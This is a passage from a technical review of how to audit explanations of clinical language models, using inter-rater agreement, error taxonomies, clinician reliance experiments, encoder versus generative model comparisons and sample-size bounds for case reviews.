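The two radiologists agree on 80 of the 100 words, so p_o is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the words, so by chance both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes p_e 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. This much less impressive figure is warranted, because both radiologists rejected only 10 of the 30 words that at least one of them rejected. They agree about the obvious words but mostly disagree about the doubtful ones, which the audit is meant to examine.

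If they had both accepted 40 words, both rejected 40 and disagreed on the other 20, they would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would have been 0.60. Auditors should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. Ratings on a five-point scale need weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

### Sorting errors in MedError

Recording the type of error is useful when reviewers agree that an output is wrong. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedError* for systems that extract facts such as falls, delirium and food insecurity from clinical notes. They tested four existing systems, some based on hand-written rules and others on transformers, using 4,237 annotated notes from hospitals that had not developed the systems. The systems made 1,187 distinct errors, of which 707 were false positives and 480 false negatives.

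Trained annotators sorted the errors into 25 categories. The most common were implied inference (the note suggests a fact without stating it), negation, and exclusion (text that shouldn't count). The mix depended on the task. The systems often missed patients who needed help moving from a bed to a chair, because notes tend to only imply this need. False alarms about falls had many causes, partly because "fall" has several meanings. A developer would fix these two problems in quite different ways, but a single accuracy figure wouldn't distinguish them.

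Liu and colleagues report agreement ratios between annotators of 0.60 in the first phase and 0.68 in the second, but don't say whether the ratios are corrected for chance. If they are plain proportions, the trained annotators still disagreed about nearly a third of the errors in the second phase. A researcher with more than ten years of experience then checked every case.

They also offer a four-phase guide covering planning, error analysis, interpretation and reporting. A report should state the unit of evaluation (a patient, document, sentence or concept), whether the evaluation targets the model's predictions or the human annotations, and which clinical settings and record systems the notes came from. These requirements are sensible, but few published case reviews meet all of them.

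MedError examines only errors, so an audit of which words a model uses must also review correct answers, which the model may have reached through a shortcut. The audit also needs an "annotation error" category, because reference labels can be wrong, as some were in the Japanese concept-marking study. Liu and colleagues removed that category because they were studying mistakes by machines. MedError's categories describe the text rather than the cause of an error, so the auditor still has to test whether a negation, for example, caused the error.

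### Three specialists in TT-XAI

Reviewers can disagree enough to obscure the difference a study is meant to measure. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) used the same kidney-stone summaries as the study of LIME and length of stay. They had a generative model explain why patients had long stays, using either the full note alone or the full note preceded by a list of automatically extracted keywords. Three medical specialists, who didn't know which prompt had produced which explanation, scored ten pairs of explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness.

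| Prompt | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full note** | 2.73 | 1.55 | 3.45 | 2.58 |
| **Keywords and full note** | 3.11 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.15 |
| **Difference** | +0.38 | +1.45 | −0.12 | +0.57 |

Most of the improvement that Miok and colleagues call "moderate but consistent" comes from Specialist 2. Without that specialist, the average difference between the two prompts falls from 0.57 to 0.13 points. For the full-note explanations, the harshest and most generous specialists differ by 1.90 points, over three times the difference between the prompts. The study reports no measure of agreement, such as kappa, and no scores for individual cases, so readers can't tell whether the specialists disagreed about particular explanations or used the scale differently.

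The averages do not fit two groups of ten scores. Ten whole-number scores always have an average with at most one decimal place, such as 2.7, but the full-note averages fit eleven scores (30/11, 17/11 and 38/11) and the keyword averages fit nine (28/9, 27/9 and 30/9). One explanation may have ended up in the wrong group, which could noticeably change the result in such a small study. A table of individual scores would have shown whether this happened.

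Another table in the paper gives scores of 3.86 for the full note and 4.01 with keywords. These are labeled expert scores in the caption, but according to the methods section, Llama 3 70B, a language model, produced them. It scored five explanations per prompt for each of 20 patients. The standard deviations were about 1.5, ten times the 0.15 difference between the two scores.

The specialists' and Llama's ratings both favour the keywords on average, and Miok and colleagues treat this as mutual support. But Llama rated the raw explanations, while the specialists rated summaries of at most three bullet points, which Llama had written from the explanations and the extracted keywords. If the keywords also went into the summaries of the full-note explanations, the two sets of summaries would have been more alike than the explanations themselves. Llama's scores were also about a point higher than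 the specialists'. Llama may score more generously, or the raw explanations may have been better than the summaries.

### Preference and correctness in CHiRPE

Experts can also agree on which explanation they like without learning whether it is correct. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates a young person's risk of psychosis from a transcribed interview. A generative model summarises each part of the interview, a BERT-type classifier labels the summaries, and SHAP identifies which words contributed. The researchers and clinicians designed new ways to present the SHAP scores together. Twenty-eight experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated seven formats for interpretability.

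| Format | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Coloured words in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written narrative | 4.08 |
| Several written narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms and one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly disliked isolated words, which is useful because most attribution methods produce them. But the ratings don't show whether any format would help an expert notice a wrong prediction, as the questionnaire didn't test that. The experts also read at the start of the questionnaire that the system was more than 90% accurate and that this was "very exciting". Since 83.6% of the interviews came from people at high risk, a system that labelled everyone as high risk would have been about 84% accurate.

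The narratives add another possible source of error. A small generative model, Qwen3-4B, wrote them from passages that SHAP had selected, and an automated check found that 6.76% of the statements contradicted the source. An expert who reads only the narrative cannot spot these contradictions. The most influential sentences come directly from the classifier's input text, and their rating did not differ significantly from those of the narrative formats. They look like the better choice for an audit, but Fong and colleagues selected them for pushing the prediction towards high risk, so they leave out evidence of lower risk.

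Testing whether an explanation format makes clinicians more accurate requires giving them cases to diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this to study how different formats of generated explanation affect physicians' diagnoses.

### Whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model

An explanation can expose a fault only if it reflects what the model did and the clinician recognises the problem. For example, a clinician who sees "ward 7" highlighted will not recognise a fault if they assume the model has a good reason for using it.

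In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians patient vignettes with AI recommendations, some of which were systematically biased. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, the biased recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which generated written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

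Hur and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP with clinician-friendly explanations and found that the format of an explanation also affected clinicians' decisions. An explanation that changes more decisions is an improvement only if those decisions needed changing.

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes an experiment with images of skin. TechFeed reports that 623 laypeople were asked to tell melanoma from ordinary moles, and 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to distinguish four other conditions, including Lyme disease. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one form of assistance. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others also received a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

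DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% without one. The explanations also frequently made them more confident in the wrong answer. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

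Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone. This difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that physicians do best without explanations, as some accounts of the study conclude. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, describes the persuasive effect as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training. Part of the contrast between laypeople and physicians may be due to the different conditions they diagnosed.

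Evidence from text is similar. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with help from a language model that cited passages from its sources. The invitation didn't mention that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Both can happen because the model was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for the study, so a physician who would get 70% right alone could improve a great deal by copying all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

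Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct AI advice than by trusting wrong advice, and that visual annotations helped them. An experiment should therefore measure how often clinicians accept the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and of wrong answers from 40% to 55%, clinicians trust the model more but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

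### Language models as reviewers

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-5.1 instead of clinicians to review explanations. Expert time is expensive, and a language model can review thousands of explanations overnight. The researchers trained ModernBERT to recognise cognitive impairment from patients' details and test results, written as text. They then combined six attribution methods into one set of scores, with and without a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

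For each patient, Mamalakis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the full text and the highest-scoring half of the tokens under each version. In ChatGPT's assessment, the version without the autoencoder highlighted artefacts, such as instruction counts and label-like patterns, while the versions with it highlighted meaningful signs of impairment. They conclude that the autoencoder makes explanations more reliable and more diagnostically valid.

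That conclusion is too strong. ChatGPT had the full text, so it could have worked out the diagnosis without the highlights. It also judged only how sensible the highlights looked. ModernBERT was correct about 72% of the time on the two-class version of the main dataset, and it may well have relied on artefacts. If it did, the explanation that ChatGPT marked down was the more faithful one. The label could also mislead a reviewer, because the "Alzheimer's" group in that dataset consists of people with mild cognitive impairment. Mamalakis and colleagues plan to involve clinicians in later work.

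How well language models match human reviewers depends on the task. The model that Zhang and colleagues used to check quotes agreed well with human annotators, but sorting errors into categories was much harder. GPT-4o, the best of the six models in *MedError*, had an F1 of 0.505 with 26 categories and 0.637 with 15. The six models did worse on errors made by transformers than on those made by rule-based systems, whose errors are easier to trace to a rule. All six are old, and newer models would probably do better.

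A more capable reviewer can still make the same errors as the model it reviews, particularly if both learned from similar text. A reviewer that inferred drug use from drinking, as Llama did, would accept "drinks heavily" as evidence of drug use. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer that misses 20% of them leaves 20 undetected, but one that makes the same faulty inference that caused most of the errors might leave 80. If this second reviewer judges the other 900 cases correctly, it will still agree with a perfect expert on 92% of cases.

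Auditors can save a lot of expert time by having a language model check narrow points, such as whether a quote appears in the note, and flag cases for a closer look. They should choose a reviewer from a different model family than the model being audited and have clinicians independently score a random sample of its decisions. The sample has to include cases the reviewer passed, because errors that both models make will be among those.

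## What comparisons of the two kinds of model have found

In several studies, researchers have run encoder-based and generative models on the same clinical texts, but they mostly measured how often the models were right. No published study appears to have compared both kinds against the same expert-marked words in the same patient records, so claims that one kind focuses better on relevant words rest on indirect evidence. Weng and colleagues looked most closely at individual cases in their X-ray study, where they examined mistakes by both ClinicalBERT and GPT-4o.

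### Wrong-side errors in 10,000 X-ray reports

Weng and colleagues collected 10,000 real reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. A radiologist found wrong-side errors in 120 of them (1.2%). A second radiologist independently labelled 500 of the reports and disagreed with the first about only one. Errors were more common in reports covering several X-ray orders (1.47%) than in those covering one (0.57%).

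The training and validation set had 7,307 reports but only 102 errors, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers created more errors by swapping some instances of "left" and "right" in the training reports. They trained ClinicalBERT on both the real and altered reports, but gave GPT-4o only a prompt.

The researchers then used two test sets. The real set had 1,804 reports, 18 of them with errors, from a branch that had supplied no training data. The synthetic set had 889 error-free reports from the other two branches, plus a copy of each in which a researcher had reversed one side word. The table's last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and report counts.

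| Test set | Model | Precision | Recall | Error-free reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real** | ClinicalBERT | 0.047 | 0.667 | 13.6% |
| **Real** | GPT-4o | 0.219 | 0.889 | 3.2% |
| **Synthetic** | ClinicalBERT | 0.984 | 0.749 | 1.2% |
| **Synthetic** | GPT-4o | 0.979 | 0.953 | 2.0% |

On the real reports, ClinicalBERT found 12 of the 18 errors and raised about 243 false alarms. GPT-4o found only four more errors (16) but raised far fewer false alarms (57).

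Weng and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in precision mainly to the rarity of real errors. That explanation fits GPT-4o fairly well. If GPT-4o had flagged 2.0% of the error-free reports in the real set, as it did in the synthetic set, its precision would still have been only about 0.31. The same calculation for ClinicalBERT gives 0.35, far above its actual precision of 0.047. ClinicalBERT flagged error-free reports 11 times as often in the real set as in the synthetic set, and the rarity of errors cannot explain that increase because it does not affect how often a model flags an error-free report.

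The reports themselves must have been harder for ClinicalBERT. Those from the new branch covered more orders on average (2.50 against 1.95), and both models' alarms were less often correct on combined reports. But the new branch can't fully explain the difference, because ClinicalBERT also flagged about 7% of the error-free reports in its own training and validation set, which came from the same branches as the synthetic set. The reports chosen for the synthetic set may therefore have been unusually easy for it.

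### Words for one model, reasoning for the other

To see what had misled ClinicalBERT, the researchers examined the 44 wrong predictions it had made on the real test set with a probability of at least 0.9. These were 38 false alarms and all six errors it had missed. Attribution software listed the five highest-scoring words in each case, and a radiologist judged 103 of the 220 words (47%) relevant to wrong-side errors. In one false alarm, the top words included "otherwise" and "obvious" but not "Lt", the abbreviation for left. The researchers concluded that ClinicalBERT often relies on features unrelated to the task.

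For GPT-4o, they read the written reasoning behind all 59 of its wrong answers on the same test set and sorted them by fault.

| Fault | Errors |
|---|---|
| Treated a valid reporting style as a wrong-side error | 28 |
| Treated another kind of error as a wrong-side error | 11 |
| Gave inconsistent or self-contradictory reasoning | 9 |
| Mismatched the body parts in the findings and the order | 7 |
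| Problem with the quality of the report | 2 |
| Defensible disagreement with the label | 1 |
| Missed a wrong-side error | 1 |

These error categories don't show which words GPT-4o relied on or whether it focused better than ClinicalBERT, even though its reasoning concerned sides and body parts. Many of the 28 errors in the largest category came from reports in which the radiologist described both sides together or legitimately left something out. GPT-4o may have used the right words in those reports and misjudged what the hospital allows. Nobody scored GPT-4o's top five words or sorted ClinicalBERT's errors by fault, although the same reporting styles may have caused many of ClinicalBERT's false alarms.

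The samples also differ. The review covered every GPT-4o error but only 44 of ClinicalBERT's roughly 249 errors, chosen because they were high-confidence predictions. It included no correct predictions by either model. If 47% of ClinicalBERT's top words were also relevant when it was right, poor focus would not explain why it was wrong, but if the figure were 80%, poor focus would be a much more likely cause.

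The paper also gives no baseline for chance. X-ray reports consist largely of words for sides, body parts and findings, so five random words might easily include two relevant ones. One radiologist judged the words, and the paper doesn't define what counted as relevant. The near-perfect agreement between the two radiologists (a kappa of 0.998) was on the labels of whole reports. The 47% is a good reason to run deletion tests on words such as "otherwise", but not a basis for ranking the two models.

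### CliniBench

In *CliniBench*, Grundmann and colleagues compared three encoders with 12 generative models at predicting a patient's discharge diagnoses from the admission note. They took the notes from MIMIC-IV and removed sections written later in the stay. They shortened the ICD codes to three characters, which left more than 1,000 possible codes in each part of the dataset.

The encoders learned the task from up to 119,025 notes. The six generative models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2, each with and without additional training to follow instructions. The generative models wrote short descriptions of the diagnoses, and software matched each description to a code. Every model had to give 20 diagnoses for each note. Main diagnosis accuracy is the share of notes for which the patient's first-listed code was among those 20.

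| Method | Hospital-wide notes | Intensive-care notes |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS (encoder) | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| BioMedBERT (encoder) | 78.2% | 72.8% |
| M2-BERT (encoder) | 60.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, no examples | 51.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, five similar patients | 53.0% | 52.1% |
| Most common codes of five similar patients | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| Most common codes of five random patients | 23.7% | 26.1% |

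Among generative models given no examples, the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct did best on the hospital-wide notes, scoring 54.1%. Asking the models to reason step by step had inconsistent effects and often made them worse.

The last two rows of the table involve no generative model. Copying the most common codes from five random patients finds the main diagnosis about a quarter of the time, and using a keyword search to find similar patients adds about 20 points. Given five examples from that search, Qwen scored only 8 to 10 points more than a simple count of the codes in such examples. The researchers also tested an ideal search that used the patients' true codes to choose the best examples. With this search, Qwen reached 62.6% on the hospital-wide notes, but a simple count reached 73.4%, so Qwen was not making full use of the examples.

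The encoders had a large advantage in training. They could learn which codes this hospital tends to assign and list first, while a generative model was given at most five patients as examples. The generative models may also have lost some correct answers when software matched their descriptions to codes. Without examples, only 5% of the descriptions from Qwen2-72B-Instruct had the official wording, and the software had to infer the code for the rest.

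Grundmann and colleagues divided the diagnosis codes into three groups by frequency, and the generative models had higher recall than the encoders in the rarest group. In the largest part of the dataset, that group contains codes with 17 or fewer training notes. An encoder can learn little from so few cases, whereas a generative model's pretraining data may have included text about the disease. However, BioMedBERT had higher recall than Qwen2-72B-Instruct (30.7% vs. 27.2%) when averaged over all codes with equal weight.

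GatorTronS and BioMedBERT performed best even though they read only the first 512 tokens of each note. Their F1 scores dropped on notes longer than about 850 tokens, while the generative models were more consistent. M2-BERT could read longer notes and its F1 dropped little on them, but it was the weakest encoder overall. The other encoders evidently lost less from truncation than they gained from other advantages.

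The researchers also reviewed 20 cases with especially low recall, all from two versions of Qwen2-72B. One common fault was repetition, such as listing "Lung Cancer", "Lung Carcinoma" and "Cancer" as separate diagnoses. Repetition appeared in 75% of the outputs produced with five examples. Another common fault was irrelevant text, such as procedures, copied parts of the note, or placeholders like "diagnosis 1".

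These faults in the models' output help explain the low scores, but they don't show which words in the notes the models relied on. A model that names lung cancer three times wastes two of its 20 guesses, though it may have read the note correctly. The review included no encoder cases, and the study did not measure attention or attribution for any model.

### The opposite result on clinical notes

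In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that newer generative models beat encoders. They tested five BERT-type models and 15 generative ones on several tasks, including predicting from clinical notes whether patients would die in hospital or return within 30 days. The strongest encoder was GatorTron. It was pretrained on more than 90 billion words of text, including hospital notes (*A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, 2025).

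Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the encoders on notes from 8,750 patients. They prompted the leading generative models without examples, and fine-tuned some of the smaller ones too. The table gives the AUROC reported in their preprint for tasks based on discharge summaries, in percent, so chance level is 50.

| Model | Use | Maximum tokens read | Death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
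| GatorTron (encoder) | Fine-tuned | 512 | 91.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 512 | 89.0 | 75.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Fine-tuned | 512 | 88.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 8,192 | 88.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 8,192 | 94.0 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 8,192 | 97.1 | 87.3 |
| o3-mini-high | Prompted | 8,192 | 97.5 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 8,192 | 97.6 | 58.2 |

The prompted models could read up to 16 times as much text as the encoders. The researchers limited all the encoders to 512 tokens, even Clinical-Longformer, which was built to accept 4,096. The limit matters a great deal for discharge summaries, where the account of the hospital stay and the patient's final condition usually come late. When both kinds of model were fine-tuned on 512 tokens, the differences were small and neither kind was consistently better.

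Predicting death from a discharge summary is also odd, because a doctor writes the summary after the outcome is known. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but they acknowledge that other clues remain and describe the task as document classification. A high score shows that a model can recognise how the stay ended, which is much easier than forecasting it.

For a real forecast, the models used notes from the first 24 hours in hospital. The test set had 200 patients, of whom 20 died. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8, GPT-5 scored 89.8 and GatorTron scored 88.0. On the discharge summaries, with 17 deaths, GatorTron's score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the 2.8-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron in the forecast could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that generative models "decisively outperform" encoders on clinical notes is too strong for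 this task. However, GatorTron had an advantage because its pretraining included notes from the same database.

This is the newest broad comparison on clinical notes, but its last experiments date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models it tested. There appears to be no similar comparison that tests the leading models of late 2026.

Zhu and colleagues also asked five clinicians to review the best generative model's reasoning in 100 cases, half based on discharge summaries and half on structured data such as laboratory values. Unlike the X-ray study, this review included correct predictions. The clinicians found invented or incorrect facts in 28% of the 60 false alarms and in none of the 39 correct predictions. But they could see each patient's true outcome, so they knew which predictions were wrong when they looked for faults.

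The models also flagged 60 of the 84 patients in the sample who did not have the predicted outcome. A model can do this and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on whether its probabilities are too high.

Clinicians rated the reasoning based on discharge summaries higher for predictions of death than for readmission, with averages of 4.30 and 2.80 out of 5 for accuracy and safety. It is unclear how well the clinicians agreed. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two reviewers, but five clinicians rating 20 cases each can cover 100 cases only once, which leaves no second ratings to compare. As in the other comparisons, nobody reviewed the words that the encoders had used.

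### Breast cancer studies with expert labels and attribution

In *ImmunoFOMO*, Sinha, Popescu and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of model on the same texts with the same expert labels, although the labels applied to whole texts and not to words. An oncologist read 188 research abstracts about immunotherapy for breast cancer and gave each the two most appropriate of nine broad labels. Five BERT-type models chose the labels whose vectors were most similar to the abstract's vector. Five generative models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose labels in response to a prompt. None of the models was trained on the task.

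The researchers repeated the test with 27 narrower labels and 177 very specific ones, then converted the answers back to the nine broad labels for scoring.

| Labels to choose from | Encoders' agreement with the oncologist | Generative models' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| 27 | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| 177 | 31.5% | 21.2% |

Both kinds of model did badly, with kappas below 0.2 throughout. Sinha and colleagues suggest that encoders are better at specific concepts because their pretraining was more specialised. A simpler explanation is that the encoders could only choose from the list of options, whereas 57% of the generative models' answers were not on the list when it had 177 options. Restricting the generative models to the list might have removed much of the gap. The study also had only one oncologist and used research abstracts instead of patient records.

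Foppen and colleagues examined individual words, but only in a generative model. They applied integrated gradients to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on consumer hardware, using 20 breast cancer cases from a public dataset. According to their abstract, the words with high scores corresponded to expected clinical factors.

The abstract mentions no encoder, expert marking or numerical measure of focus, so the result can't be compared with the 47% for ClinicalBERT. It also doesn't explain how the researchers decided which factors to expect. Foppen and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and describe the scores as statistical associations. The work shows that a hospital could produce such attributions on its own computers, which is useful for auditing confidential records.

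### The case that encoders focus better

An encoder can learn from thousands of labelled cases which words matter for a particular decision. It reads each finding with the text on both sides, and it has no long prompt or earlier output to draw its attribution away from the record. GatorTronS's lead in *CliniBench* is consistent with this explanation, as is the finding by Beckh and colleagues that their best encoder usually highlighted at least one word that coders had marked.

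Training on labels rewards a model for using any word that predicts the label, which weakens this argument. In *CliniBench*, an encoder could gain accuracy from the hospital's coding habits as well as from signs of disease. ClinicalBERT learned to detect wrong-side errors partly from artificial swaps, and many of its top words in the reviewed errors were irrelevant. Beckh and colleagues measured focus directly but tested no generative models.

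### The case that generative models focus better

A clinician can tell a generative model what counts as evidence. When Li and colleagues showed Gemini five notes with marked evidence, its F1 for finding evidence of high blood pressure roughly doubled. Prompted models are also not trained on the local labels, so they have less opportunity to learn local shortcuts. They may be able to identify diseases too rare for an encoder to learn from examples, as the recall results in *CliniBench* suggest.

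The most direct evidence in favor of generative models is that Gemini's quotations matched the annotators' marks much better than the attention of the encoder PLM-ICD did. But Gemini was given the correct code in advance, so the two models were not compared under the same conditions. Generative models also use shortcuts learned in pretraining, such as Llama's tendency to infer drug use from drinking.

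It is also unclear whether moving to a new hospital affects generative models less than encoder-based ones. In the X-ray study, GPT-4o flagged far fewer error-free reports than ClinicalBERT, but the share flagged roughly doubled for both models between the training branches and the new branch, from 1.7% to 3.2% for GPT-4o and from 7.2% to 13.6% for ClinicalBERT.

### The case that task and training matter more

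The results vary greatly within each kind of model. Weng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, another encoder, on the generated errors. It found none of the 18 real errors, while ClinicalBERT found 12. In the *ClinicRealm* preprint, which tested models on discharge summaries, DeepSeek-R1 was the best at recognising deaths and among the worst at predicting readmission. In the ClinTrace results, a general and a medically trained generative model may differ similarly in how well they trace statements to their sources.

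Changing the task can help more than changing the model. In another part of the X-ray study, GPT-4o only extracted the body parts and sides from each report, and hand-written rules compared them with the order. This combination found as many real errors as GPT-4o alone but reduced false alarms from 57 to 7, raising precision from 0.219 to 0.696. In the Japanese concept-marking study, the best decoder also scored higher when it labelled tokens than when it wrote out marked text.

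On accuracy, this is the best supported of the three claims. *CliniBench* and *ClinicRealm* reached opposite conclusions about architecture, but they also differed in task, amount of training data, input length and the age of the generative models. When Zhu and colleagues gave encoders and decoders similar training and the same 512 tokens, most of the difference disappeared.

The claim is still mostly an extrapolation when applied to focus. The doubling of Gemini's F1 supports it, because only the instructions changed. But accuracy and focus don't always change together. Lehman and colleagues increased their model's attention on marked evidence, and its accuracy hardly changed. Two models with equal accuracy could therefore still rely on very different words.

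## What reviewed cases can show about reliability

Suppose a radiologist reviews 20 of a model's outputs and finds that the model relied on the right words every time. The hospital would like to conclude that the model is reliable, meaning that it will usually be right about future patients and that its confidence will match how often it is right. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The reviewed cases are representative of those the model will meet in use.
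2. The explanations are faithful, so the highlighted words are the ones that drove the output.
3. The reviewers' judgements of relevance are sound.
4. A model that relies on the right words gives the right answer.
5. Conditions stay the same after the review.

A hospital that only wants to know how accurate the model is today can count the correct answers in a random sample of cases. The words the model attends to matter because a shortcut can make a model accurate for a while. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so accuracy on them overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere.

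### Representative cases

If the reviewed cases are a random sample, the auditor can calculate what a clean review rules out. When a fault affects a share p of all cases, the chance that n random cases contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random cases, no fault found | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Chance of missing a fault present in 1 case in 50 |
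|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

For samples of more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. An auditor who wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01, and the bound for 20 clean cases rises to 21%.

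A fault rate of 1 case in 50 is realistic. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists two evaluations, which found one invented fact in 50 AI-assisted notes and two hallucinations in 100 summaries. At that rate, a 20-case review would include no faulty cases about two times in three, and an auditor would need 149 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Omissions were much more common in the same evaluations (6 in 50 notes and 25 in 100 summaries), so even a short review would probably include some.

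A fault in the sample goes uncounted if the reviewer overlooks it. Omissions are especially easy to overlook because, as *For the record* explains, the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. If reviewers notice only half of the faults, the auditor needs 299 cases instead of 149. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises researchers who have counted zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. *From authoring to editing* argues that the published evidence on software that drafts notes from recorded consultations doesn't measure whether clinicians catch the errors.

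The bounds also fail if the sample isn't random. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes, which would be plenty for a random sample. But the results would overstate the fault rate if physicians mostly evaluated notes that had annoyed them, and could understate it if they skipped the evaluation on busy days.

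Researchers sometimes have good reasons to choose unrepresentative cases. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, had seven cancer specialists check documents in which Llama-3.3-70B explained treatment decisions to patients in plain German. The researchers favored cases with a treatment recommendation because these are more complex and leave more room for error. Of the 25 cases they chose, 20 (80%) included one, compared with 45% of the 269 cases in the hospital's larger collection. The sample was good for finding errors, but its error rate doesn't apply to the whole collection.

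*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested how well models and people could find 127 errors planted in reports. To learn how common real errors were, the researchers checked a separate sample of 800 consecutive reports and found 117 errors, or 14.6 per 100 reports.

### Reviewing only errors

Weng and colleagues reviewed 44 confident mistakes by ClinicalBERT, only 18% of its roughly 249 errors on the real X-ray reports. That total follows from the published precision and recall. ClinicalBERT found 12 wrong-side errors and missed 6. The 12 it found made up 4.7% of its alarms, so it raised about 12 / 0.047 = 255 alarms, of which about 243 were false. The review covered all 6 misses but only 38 of the false alarms, or 16%.

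The review shows how often focus was poor when ClinicalBERT was wrong, but a hospital would want to know how often ClinicalBERT is wrong when its focus is poor. Calculating that also requires knowing how often focus was poor in the roughly 1,555 correct predictions, which nobody reviewed. The table assumes that reviewers examined all 249 errors and judged the focus poor in 60% of them. It shows how often ClinicalBERT would be wrong when its focus is poor, using three invented rates of poor focus among the correct predictions.

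| Correct predictions with poor focus | Error rate when focus is poor | Error rate when focus is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 14% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% |

If focus is poor in 60% of a model's errors but only 10% of its correct predictions, poor focus is a strong warning sign. If focus is also poor in 60% of the correct predictions, it doesn't help identify errors. If that figure is 90%, reports with poor focus are less likely to be wrong than the others. A review of errors alone can't distinguish between these three situations.

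The same problem affects conclusions about confidence. ClinicalBERT made 44 errors with a predicted probability of at least 0.9, but this count alone doesn't show that it was overconfident. If it also made 1,000 correct predictions at that level, only about 4% of its confident predictions were wrong, which is what a well-calibrated model might produce.

Reviewing errors is still useful if researchers are clear about its purpose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives examples of errors in low-scoring discharge instructions that could harm patients, and states that it did not estimate how common such errors were.

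### Several words from one case

Weng and colleagues' figure of 47% relevant words comes from 220 words, five from each of 44 reports. Words from the same report are not independent, so the sample provides less evidence than 220 independent words would. If the model handles a report with an unusual layout poorly, all five words from that report may be irrelevant for the same reason.

Statisticians account for this with the design effect. With m words per report and a correlation of ρ between words in the same report, the effective sample size is

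$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

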